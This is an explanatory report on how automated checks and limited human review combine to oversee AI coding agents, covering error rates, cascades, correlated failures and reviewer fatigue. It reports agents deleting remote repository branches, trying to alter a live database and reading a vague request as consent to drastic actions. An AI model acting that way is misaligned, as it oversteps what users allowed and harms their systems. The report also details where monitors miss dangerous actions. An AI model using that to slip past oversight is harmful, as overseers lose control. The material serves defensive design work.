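# Automated Checks and Human Review: Designing Oversight Around Limited Human Attention

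## What automated checks and human reviewers each contribute

Organisations that let software make decisions usually check those decisions in two ways. They use automated checks to test each decision against rules or score it with a model, and they ask people to review some or all of the decisions. Software can check every decision, but people don't have the time, so someone has to decide which cases people should review and what happens to the rest.

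One example is the AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes code and runs commands on its user's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users by default to approve commands and file changes one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this meant dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day for one developer, often in the middle of other work. Nearly all of these commands are harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes incidents including an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository, and another that tried to alter the structure of a live database.

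Users approved 97% of the prompts, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that many people approve single commands by reflex. The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of this, because most of the prompts deserved approval. Anthropic's interpretation of the gap is plausible, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, and Anthropic was arguing at the time for its own automated replacement for the prompts.

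An automated check costs little to run per case, and it examines the five-hundredth command exactly as it examined the first. But it covers only what its builders equipped it to detect. Anthropic reviewed the dangerous actions that its check had let through and found that in most of them, the check had correctly identified the danger, such as a command that overwrites a project's shared history, but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. In that example, the user had typed "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the check treated this as consent to something far more drastic.

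People know what they meant by the words they typed. They can also judge context that no log records and recognise trouble that nobody thought to write a rule for. To do this, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer must receive the relevant information, spot it, interpret it correctly, and have both the authority and a workable way to intervene. A reviewer who has the responsibility but lacks these means gives only an illusion of control. Each step takes time, so one person can properly review a handful of cases a day, but not five hundred.

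### Counting the errors

A *check* is any step, by software or a person, that can stop or flag a decision before it takes effect. A *layer* is one of several checks on the same decision. In a hypothetical example of a single layer, an agent proposes 500 actions in a day, 10 of them are dangerous, and an automated check looks at all 500.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
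| Harmless actions | 49 | 441 | 490 |
| All actions | 58 | 442 | 500 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are in fact harmful or wrong, here 10 in 500, or 2%. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that the check lets through, 1 in 10. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 49 in 490, which also comes to 10%. (Engineers often write "false-negative rate" and "false-positive rate" for these two. Medical papers count the successes instead, as "sensitivity" and "specificity".)

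A check can become a nuisance to reviewers without becoming less accurate if dangerous actions become rarer. About one in six of the 58 flagged actions is dangerous, so reviewing them feels worthwhile. Suppose the agent improves and only one action in 500 is dangerous. Over ten days, the same check, with the same error rates, flags 9 dangerous actions and 499 harmless ones, so the reviewer finds a dangerous one about once in 56 tries. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) explains that, in medical tests generally, the share of positive results that are correct falls as the condition becomes rarer.

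### Four ways to combine checks

A designer who adds a second, equally good check must choose how to combine the two verdicts. The figures below assume that the checks make mistakes independently. Böttcher and colleagues say that medical writers commonly assume this because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers seldom report how dependent their tests are on one another. Real checks often share mistakes, so the figures, especially those for misses, may make the "any layer" rule look better than it is.

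If *any layer can block*, a dangerous action gets past both checks only once every ten days, compared with once a day for a single check, but the number of harmless actions flagged rises from 49 to 93 a day. If *all layers must agree to block*, false alarms fall to about 5 a day, but about 2 dangerous actions a day get through. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (2024) gives the clinicians' names for these two rules, "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". A *majority vote* needs at least three checks. Three checks of this quality give fewer false alarms than a single check (about 14 a day) and fewer misses (one every three or four days), but all three have to be built and run.

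A *cascade* saves work by running a quick check on every case and a more laborious one only on the cases the first flags. The errors are the same as when both checks run on every case and both must flag it, but the second check runs on 58 actions instead of 500. Public health programmes have long worked like this. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* (2020), on tests for neglected tropical diseases, describes the usual order, which is familiar from HIV testing. Everyone first takes a test that catches nearly every infection, and those who test positive then take a more specific one. The second test can be expensive because few people need it. In a variant, only people whose first result was unclear take the second test.

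Claude Code's automated approval contains a cascade of this kind. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, gives a yes or no, and a slower check reasons through whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by its own staff, Anthropic found that the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. The exact size of that rise is uncertain because the sample is small, but a rise is expected because the second stage can only clear actions the filter flagged, so it can add misses but not remove them. When the software has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and asks the user. Passing a case from an automated check to a person is called *escalation*. The person is the last stage of the cascade and the only one that takes up human attention.

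Human reviewers at the last stage don't see actions that an earlier stage passed. In the table, one of the 442 actions that passed without human review is dangerous, and a reviewer will miss it no matter how carefully they check the list of 58.

### Where the person stands

"Human in the loop" can describe several different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort them by what happens if the person does nothing.

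A reviewer who must approve each case before the decision takes effect is called a gate, even if the approval is a routine signature. If the same person instead has thirty seconds to object before the software proceeds, they are a switch. The two jobs may look alike in a process diagram, but when the reviewer is away, decisions stop under the first arrangement and continue unsupervised under the second.

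Someone who handles escalations decides whether to approve the few cases the software sends and has no part in the others. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call this person an "approver", whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or when an action is consequential. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has similarly argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach people. This approach depends on selecting the right cases, and Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent could reliably identify which of its actions are consequential.

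A third person samples decisions afterwards, from daily logs or in a weekly audit. This reviewer can change how the system handles later decisions but cannot stop the ones under review, and so is not strictly a check. (If the organisation holds a batch back until the review is over, Baum and Laux count that as real-time review with a delay.) Unlike escalation, sampling can reach cases that the software passed. With the numbers above, a reviewer who carefully reads 44 of the 442 passed actions each day will find a missed one about every ten days. This is slow but gives some idea of the miss rate.

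Last, a person's role may be limited to setting rules for what the system may do and where its thresholds lie. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, though a person can still adjust the distance at which the brakes trigger. This differs from ordinary design because the person can look at the results and revise the rules.

Most organisations will mix these jobs. Gaube and colleagues describe an operator who watches single outputs, a specialist who takes the borderline cases and developers who follow the system's behaviour over time. Spreading the work risks each person leaving it to someone else, as might have happened in one of their examples, a hiring system where two people formally shared the oversight.

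### What wears the reviewer down

Four human limits matter for oversight. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals as a watch goes on. Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025) traces the finding to laboratory studies by Mackworth in 1948. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) recounts. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when available evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard division into omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, where they follow a machine's wrong advice. The fourth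 limit is loss of practice. People gain the skill to judge a system's work by doing that work themselves, and, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out, the system now does it instead.

Automated layers can ease or worsen these limits. The cascade in the example raises the share of the reviewer's cases that are dangerous from 2% to about 16%, which should weaken the prevalence effect. A safer agent lowers that share again.

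### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where computers were taking over routine control and operators stayed on to watch. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. Designers also leave operators with whatever tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and designers give little thought to helping operators do them.

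Two kinds of task remain: watching that the automatic system works, and taking over when it doesn't.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After long enough spent watching, the expert may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people easily retrieve only what they use often, and they build such knowledge by acting and seeing what follows. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Manual operators would also come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas someone summoned by an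 alarm has to act with very little information. Since a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, it requires more skill than average from an operator whose skills have faded.

Bainbridge concluded from vigilance studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that the company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and now asks the operator to confirm that its decisions are correct, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time and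 can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision in the first place, it is hard to see what that verdict is worth.

She found drawbacks in most of the remedies. Rare events need alarms, even "alarms on alarms", but a wall of flashing red lights confuses people. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so automatic systems ought to fail obviously. Operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators get less practice from responding to alarms on the job.

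*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to someone approving an agent's commands. That reviewer doesn't need a feel for a valve and, unlike a pilot, can often let a decision wait ten minutes. Bainbridge acknowledged that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, which supports sending reviewers a few cases and letting them take their time. Her argument about knowledge does apply. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend it to AI agents with the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite experienced developers who treat an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and who assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence consists of users' own accounts. Still, the argument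 points to a conflict that designers cannot avoid, because sending people fewer cases makes better use of their limited attention but also gives them less practice.

More human review is not always safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. The second guard's reviewer may be approving by habit long before a dangerous action comes up, even though that guard looks more careful. The failure may not be visible, because review can be overloaded well before an accident gets through (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

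Suppose the reviewer with 58 flagged actions a day gets a second automated check. The same software can lengthen or shorten the list, depending on how the two checks are combined. If either check can flag an action, the list grows to about 103. If both must agree, it shrinks to 13, but the number of dangerous actions that no person sees rises from one a day to two. When does another automated layer relieve the reviewer, and when does it only add alarms or false assurance?

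## The mathematics of redundant checks and shared failures

It takes two calculations, one for misses and one for false alarms, to work out whether another automated check relieves or burdens a reviewer. Both are easy if the checks are *independent*, which here means that a check is no more or less likely to get a case wrong when another check has gotten it wrong.

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example, which proposes 500 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous, has three independent checks, any of which can block an action. Each check misses 10% of dangerous actions and falsely flags 5% of harmless ones. A dangerous action gets through only if all three checks miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Adding checks also increases false alarms, because a harmless action must pass all three. The probability of that is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7%, so the checks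 flag the other 14.3% of harmless actions. For *k* independent checks, each with miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, the combined miss rate is *m*ᵏ and the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

| Checks that must flag an action to block it | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only check | 10% | 5% | 1 a day | 25 a day |
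| Any of three | 0.1% | 14.3% | 1 in 100 days | 70 a day |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 2 a week | 4 a day |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% | nearly 3 a day | 1 in 16 days |

Under the "any" rule, adding more checks eventually creates mostly extra work, even if the checks are perfectly independent. Each new check catches nine-tenths of the dangerous actions that the others missed, but soon very few are left to catch. A fourth check would catch one more dangerous action about every 111 days. It would also raise the number of harmless actions flagged from 70 to 91 a day, so reviewers would have to read roughly 2,300 extra harmless actions for each extra catch. With ten checks, 40% of harmless actions would be flagged.

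### Majority votes

In a majority vote of three checks, a dangerous action gets through if exactly two miss it (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) or all three do (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), for a total miss rate of 2.8%. With five checks, the miss rate falls to 0.9% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%.

The general result is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) states that if each voter is better than chance and votes independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows and approaches certainty. Both conditions matter. If each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. For example, when each check misses 60% of dangerous actions, a majority vote of three checks misses 65% and a majority vote of nine misses 73%.

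A check can appear to meet the first condition without meeting it. A check that approves everything is correct on 98% of the agent's actions, because 98% are harmless, but it misses every dangerous one. The theorem has to hold for dangerous and harmless actions separately.

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computing machine from unreliable components by running copies of each signal and correcting random faults by majority vote. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, writes that if component failures were independent, one could build arbitrarily reliable systems from arbitrarily unreliable components. But he calls such results little more than mathematical curiosities, because complete independence is rarely, and probably never, a justified assumption.

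### Failures with a shared cause

Littlewood's example is an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If each pump fails to start one time in ten and the failures are independent, the system fails one time in a hundred. But if pumps of this type fail only in certain conditions, and those conditions arise one time in ten and stop every such pump, the system also fails one time in ten and the second pump adds no protection. Real systems fall somewhere between these two cases.

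When several components fail for the same reason, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. The simplest way to put a number on it is the *beta-factor model*, which splits each component's failures into two parts. A fraction, beta (β), comes from causes that take out every component in the group at once. The rest strike components one at a time. For *k* checks that each miss a share *m* of dangerous actions, the share that gets past all of them is then approximately

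β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)ᵏ

Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of dangerous actions, and a fifth of those misses are shared. Then all three miss the same 2% of dangerous actions, and each misses another 8% independently. The chance that all three miss an action for separate reasons is 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.05%. Together they miss about 2.05% of dangerous actions, roughly twenty times the 0.1% they would miss if all their failures were independent. At ten dangerous actions a day, one gets through about every five days instead of every hundred. A fourth check with the same shared misses lowers the rate to about 2.00%, and adding more such checks cannot lower it below 2%.

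Shared errors reduce false alarms only slightly. Checks that wrongly flag the same harmless action raise one alarm instead of several, but if a fifth of the false alarms are shared too, the combined false-alarm rate only falls from 14.3% to about 12.5%. The reviewer's queue is nearly as long as before, while the protection is twenty times weaker than simple multiplication implies.

Littlewood cites a 1981 hardware study that had some data for values of beta between 0.07 and 0.4. Software checks may fall outside that range, but if they fell within it, the three checks above would together miss between 0.8% and 4% of dangerous actions. In an example from the same study, a system of three components needs two of them working and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. With independent failures, each component could fail 1.8% of the time. With realistic common-cause failures, each has to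 fail less than 0.5% of the time.

Littlewood also doubts that beta stays constant, because work that makes each component more reliable may not remove the faults they share. Suppose the builders of the three checks halve each miss rate, from 10% to 5%, by fixing only faults peculiar to each check. The shared 2% remains, so beta rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Each check looks much better when examined alone, but the combined miss rate falls only from 2.05% to 2.00%.

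Nuclear engineers have largely replaced the beta-factor model because it recognises only two kinds of event: one component failing or the whole group failing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the alternatives in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its risk analysts. For its own models, the NRC uses past records to estimate the share of failure events in which exactly one component failed, exactly two failed, and so on. It still considers the beta-factor model useful where data are scarce, as they are for most people who stack checks on software decisions.

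After one component fails, nuclear plant operators often test the others, find that they work, and argue that the failure was isolated. Under NRC rules, analysts can't lower the estimated risk of a common-cause failure on this basis. Such failures are rare even among components that share a weakness, so the other components would normally pass the test anyway. Similarly, if one of three checks misses a dangerous action and the other two catch it, that is weak evidence that the three are independent.

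### The effective number of checks

Another way to describe dependence starts from correlation. For every case, write down a 1 if a check got it wrong and a 0 if it got it right, then compare the columns for two checks. Their correlation, ρ (rho), is 0 if the checks make mistakes independently and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. The *effective number of checks* is how many fully independent checks would carry as much information as *k* correlated ones:

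*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) credits the idea to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. If *k* independent errors each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*k*. If every pair of errors instead has the same positive correlation ρ, the variance of the average rises to σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*. Setting this equal to σ²/*n*, the variance of the average of *n* independent errors, gives *n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

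Nine checks with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent checks. Adding more checks can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here. Even a hundred checks would be worth only 2.46. Kohli measured a similar correlation, 0.39, among nine AI models from seven developers.

Lowering the correlation between checks can help far more than adding new ones. Three checks with a correlation of 0.2 are worth exactly as much as nine with a correlation of 0.4, and cost a third as much to run.

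The formula for the effective number describes averaging, not the chance that every check misses the same case, so putting its result back into the multiplication rule is a mistake. For nine checks worth 2.1 independent ones, the rule would predict that all nine together miss 0.1 to the power of 2.1, or 0.7%, of dangerous actions. If the correlation of 0.4 comes from a shared cause that defeats all nine checks at once, they together miss about 4.3%, six times as many.

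### Why separately built checks still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why checks can still share failures when separate teams build them without talking to each other. They were working at NASA on programs that would run side by side and vote, for uses such as flight control.

Their argument starts with a single input *x*. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for the same task, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them that fail on *x*. Pick two programs at random. On this particular input they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)². But in use the input varies, and the chance of a double failure is the average of θ(*x*)² over all the inputs that might arrive. By the definition of variance,

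average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the value we would get if failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. When some inputs are harder than others, separately built programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never met and share no code.

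Suppose nine-tenths of dangerous actions are fairly easy to recognise, and each of the three checks misses 5% of them. The remaining tenth are hard, and each check misses 55%. Each check still misses 10% overall. But if the first check misses an action, that action is probably one of the hard ones, so the chance that the second check also misses it is 32.5%, not 10%. All three checks miss about 1.7% of dangerous actions, roughly seventeen times the 0.1% expected if their failures were independent. The checks fail together because the same actions are hard for all of them, even though the separation between the teams held.

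Majority voting fails differently. Each check is wrong more often than right on the hard actions, so the Condorcet theorem works in reverse there, and adding checks makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A majority of three misses 6.4% of all dangerous actions, compared with 2.8% if the checks were independent. A majority of five misses 6.0%, but adding more checks raises the rate back towards the 10% that a single check misses. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a similar case in which seven programs worked best, and others in which a large enough panel did worse than one program.

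Redundancy usually still helps, but less than expected. In one calculation, the average program failed twice in 10,000 runs, and the designer wanted the voting system to fail less than once in a billion. That would take five programs if their failures were independent, but it took seventeen in the model. The spread of difficulty in the model was an assumption, because nobody had measured one, so the seventeen only illustrates how large the effect could be.

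Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams have to use deliberately different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail is

(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent programs would.

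For example, one check might compare each command with a list of known dangerous patterns, while another runs the command on a copy of the system and looks at what changed. Suppose, as before, that each check misses 55% of the tenth of dangerous actions that is hardest for it and 5% of the rest, but that the two hard tenths don't overlap. Together they miss 0.75% of dangerous actions. Two independent checks would miss 1%, and two checks built by the same method would miss 3.25%.

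Better-than-independent checks are theoretically possible, but Littlewood himself thought a negative covariance unlikely in practice. It is safer to conclude that, other things being equal, making teams use different methods does at least as well as leaving the choice to them, though a different but much worse method could cancel the gain. The benefits are harder to determine when checks vote. For systems that need two of three programs to be right, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix that didn't depend on conditions nobody can verify.

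Checks can also become less diverse after they are built. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, point out that some kinds of testing make each program more reliable but also make the programs more alike. An organisation that tunes all its checks on the same list of past incidents could be making this trade without noticing.

### What makes checks differ in practice

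Good design can't help a check that has the wrong facts. In the earlier incident where a user typed "clean up the PR", a second check that read only the same sentence might have misread it the same way. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates a panel of three reviewers assessing unsafe tasks, in which the panel fails if two of them fail. Adding a fault to the information all three observed raised the panel's failure rate from 0.4% to 99.6%.

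Checks that use different methods, such as a learned model, a fixed rule and a mathematical proof, tend to have different weaknesses. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that fixed analysis tools and formal proofs can restore independence between an AI model that writes code and one that checks it, but only for the kinds of fault those tools cover.

AI models from different companies can share failures because they were trained on similar data. Ghanem notes that using a different vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the underlying model, but both vendors may have trained on much the same public code. The NRC similarly warns its analysts that hardware from different manufacturers doesn't necessarily differ in design.

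Checks can also share a specification, the statement of what counts as a wrong decision. If it leaves out a danger, every check that follows it will let that danger through. Changing the model or the vendor can't fix this, and neither can proving that the software meets the specification.

Shared maintenance can undo the benefit of making checks different in other ways. The same person may update every check on the same afternoon, or one expired password may disconnect them all. The NRC lists maintenance among the factors that couple failures, along with operating conditions, environment, and design or manufacturer. It also records a 1998 case at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, where packing failed in both the backup pumps driven by electric motors and those driven by steam turbines.

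The comparison should also include the system under review. Ghanem applies the covariance formula to a builder and its checker, so the same check may be independent of one builder and closely correlated with another. For example, a check based on the model that wrote the code may share that model's weaknesses and miss the code's mistakes.

A human reviewer can share the software's failures, even though the two seem to differ in nearly every way, because the reviewer may see only the software's summary and may work from the same incomplete policy. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. The value of human review can therefore depend on the order in which a screen presents information.

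### Why an average correlation is not enough

With more than two checks, the exact correlation between every pair doesn't determine how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, but a small made-up example also shows it. Three checks examine the same 1,000 dangerous actions. Each misses 100, and each pair has 28 misses in common, which makes every pairwise correlation 0.2. At least two patterns of misses fit these numbers, and they differ in how many actions all three checks miss.

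| Number of checks that miss the action | Actions in pattern A | Actions in pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 756 | 784 |
| Exactly one | 216 | 132 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 84 |
| All three | 28 | 0 |

Each pair of checks shares 28 misses, which are the same 28 for every pair in pattern A and a separate 28 for each pair in pattern B. The individual miss rates, the correlations and the effective number of checks (2.1) are identical in both patterns. Yet if any single check can block an action, 28 dangerous actions get through in pattern A and none in pattern B. If two checks must agree to block, 28 get through in pattern A and 84 in pattern B. A designer who knew only the correlations couldn't tell which rule to use.

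A statistical model fitted to pairwise correlations can underestimate how often all checks fail together, and the gap can widen as checks are added. Chen considers a model in which every check fails on a fraction π of cases and, on all other cases, each of *k* checks fails independently with probability *a*. All of them fail together with probability π + (1 − π)*a*ᵏ, which falls towards π as *k* grows. A Gaussian copula is a common statistical model that treats failures as the result of smoothly varying hidden scores. When fitted to the same pairwise correlations, it predicts that the joint failure rate will keep shrinking towards zero. Among 67 AI models, Chen found that all failed together on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while the fitted copula predicted 2.3%.

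A single average also combines misses with false alarms, and the checks' errors may be more strongly correlated for one than for the other. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that some pairs of AI models had more strongly correlated errors on the bad cases. Those are the cases that matter for a safety check, but they are also the rarest in most workplaces, so they hardly affect the overall average.

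### Finding the size of the correlation

The values that go into these models have to come from elsewhere. Popov and Littlewood call the Eckhardt–Lee model essentially conceptual because it is so hard to estimate how difficulty varies across real inputs. Beta is also hard to estimate, and the value of one fifth used above is an assumption that could as easily have been a tenth or a half.

The checks can't reveal the answer by themselves either. Afrin and Shihab prove this for checks that give scores. If every check rates an action two points safer than it is, the scores and the disagreements between them look exactly as they would if the action were two points safer. Disagreement exposes only the errors that checks don't share, so somebody has to know the right answer from another source to find the shared ones.

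One way to measure how often checks fail together is to plant cases whose answers are known. For a builder and its checker, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of cases in which a flaw escapes both by the share expected if they failed independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and anything higher means correlated failure. The same approach works for a stack of checks, but it needs many cases. With 200 planted dangerous actions, the three checks would all miss about 4 if a fifth of their misses are shared, and most likely none if they are independent, which is enough to tell the two apart fairly well. But to show with 95% confidence that the combined miss rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 dangerous actions without a single joint miss. The agent in the example takes 300 days to produce that many. The planted cases must also be as hard as the real ones, or the test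 will overstate how well the checks work.

Even good data on a type of check might not show how often a particular set of checks will fail together. Littlewood recalls an experiment with 27 programs written for the same task, several of which shared faults. A difficult input could have made none, one, two or all three programs in a voting system fail, depending on which three were chosen. He concluded that when safety is at stake and nobody can measure the benefit of redundancy, only conservative assumptions are acceptable. An organisation with three untested checks would then have to plan for a combined miss rate closer to 2% than 0.1%, or higher if it can't rule out a larger shared fraction.

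## Models of how to spend limited human review

Whether an alarm is worth a reviewer's time depends on the checks' error rates, how much damage the action could do, how likely the reviewer is to notice the problem, and what else the reviewer could be doing.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an action has probability *p* of being harmful and would cause a loss *L* if it were. Letting it through costs *pL* on average. A review costs *c*, and the reviewer catches a harmful action with probability *d*, so the average cost with a review is *c* + *pL*(1 − *d*). This is less than *pL* when

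*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Reviewers also block some harmless actions, and *c* should include the average cost of that.

This section uses one invented example throughout. A company's software agents take 100,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and its reviewers can properly examine 500. A harmful action costs $10,000, a review costs $10, and a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions they examine. A review pays for itself if the action's chance of being harmful is above 10/(10,000 × 0.8), or 0.125%. An action picked at random has a 0.1% chance, so reviewing it prevents $8 of expected loss at a cost of $10. A random daily sample of 500 contains, on average, one harmful action every two days.

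*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler version for an AI agent that must either act on its own prediction or ask a person. The agent should ask when its probability of being wrong is higher than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should ask when it is less than 75% likely to be right.

Their version treats the person's answer as correct by definition, which amounts to setting *d*, the chance that the reviewer recognises a harmful action, to 1. In real reviews, *d* can change the order of priority. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of being harmful and another has a 2% chance. If the reviewer would recognise the first kind of harm one time in ten and the second nine times in ten, reviewing the second action prevents almost twice as much harm on average.

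### Ranking cases when reviewers are scarce

If the company adds an automated check that catches 95% of harmful actions and falsely flags 5% of harmless ones, the check will flag 95 harmful actions and 4,995 harmless ones, 5,090 in all. Almost 2% of these are harmful, so each review prevents about $149 of expected loss and costs $10. Under the basic rule, the company should review all of them, but that is ten times what its reviewers can handle. If they pick 500 flagged actions at random, they will see about 9 of the 95 harmful ones.

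Once reviewers are fully occupied, each review takes time from another. The best plan is to rank actions by *p* × *L* × *d* and work down the list until the time runs out. If some reviews take longer than others, the ranking should use this value per minute of review. Mathematicians call this the fractional knapsack problem, because it resembles filling a bag with the goods worth most per kilogram. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same kind of rule for statistical tests that combine AI scores with a limited budget for human judgments.

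A second automated check can do much of this ranking. Suppose it runs only on the 5,090 flagged actions and keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. The day's actions then fall into three groups.

| Group | Actions a day | Harmful | Share harmful | Loss prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both checks | 335 | 85.5 | 25.5% | $2,040 |
| Flagged by the first, cleared by the second | 4,755 | 9.5 | 0.2% | $16 |
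| Passed by the first check | 94,910 | 5 | 0.005% | $0.42 |

Reviewers can now read everything that both checks flag, and a quarter of it is harmful. The team in the example sees about 86 harmful actions a day with the second check, compared with 9 without it. However, 14 or 15 harmful actions a day never reach a reviewer, two-thirds of them because the second check cleared them. A team large enough to read all 5,090 actions that the first check flags would therefore see more harmful actions without the second check.

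The company could instead tell its reviewers to hurry through all 5,090 actions. With the second check, they catch 80% of 85.5 harmful actions, or about 68. To catch as many from the longer list, they would have to spot 72% of its harmful actions while spending a tenth of the usual time on each action they review.

The second check also weakens the case for hiring more reviewers. Without it, one more review a day prevents $149 of expected loss. Once the check is in place, reviewers have time for 165 actions beyond the 335, and the most valuable of those extra reviews are worth about $16 each, not much more than they cost.

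These benefits depend heavily on the second check's 5% false-alarm rate, which applies to harmless actions the first check has already flagged. Such actions are probably harder to classify than average, for the reasons Eckhardt and Lee gave. A check that falsely flags 5% of ordinary actions might falsely flag 20% of these, and reviewers would then receive about 1,085 actions a day, more than twice their capacity. Anyone building a cascade like the two-stage filter in Claude Code should therefore test the second stage on the actions the first stage flags.

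### Reviewers who tire

So far *d* has stayed at 80% no matter how many actions a reviewer reads. Turan used 125 coding-agent actions to simulate a reviewer who makes no mistakes for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a floor of 20%. When the reviewer began to tire after 25 reviews, escalating everything let 57% of dangerous actions through, while escalating only 64% of the actions let 42% of dangerous actions through. When the reviewer lasted for 50, the best policy escalated 72% of the actions and let 22% of dangerous actions through, compared with 39% for escalating everything.

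Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. Turan also labeled two-thirds of the test actions as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The simulation is a good reason to look for an optimum below full escalation, but a company can't use it to find that optimum.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes software that routes each case based partly on the reviewer's accumulated workload. It sets both a minimum and a maximum workload for the reviewer. The minimum might also preserve some of the practice that Bainbridge thought operators were losing.

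### Deciding which cases the software can handle

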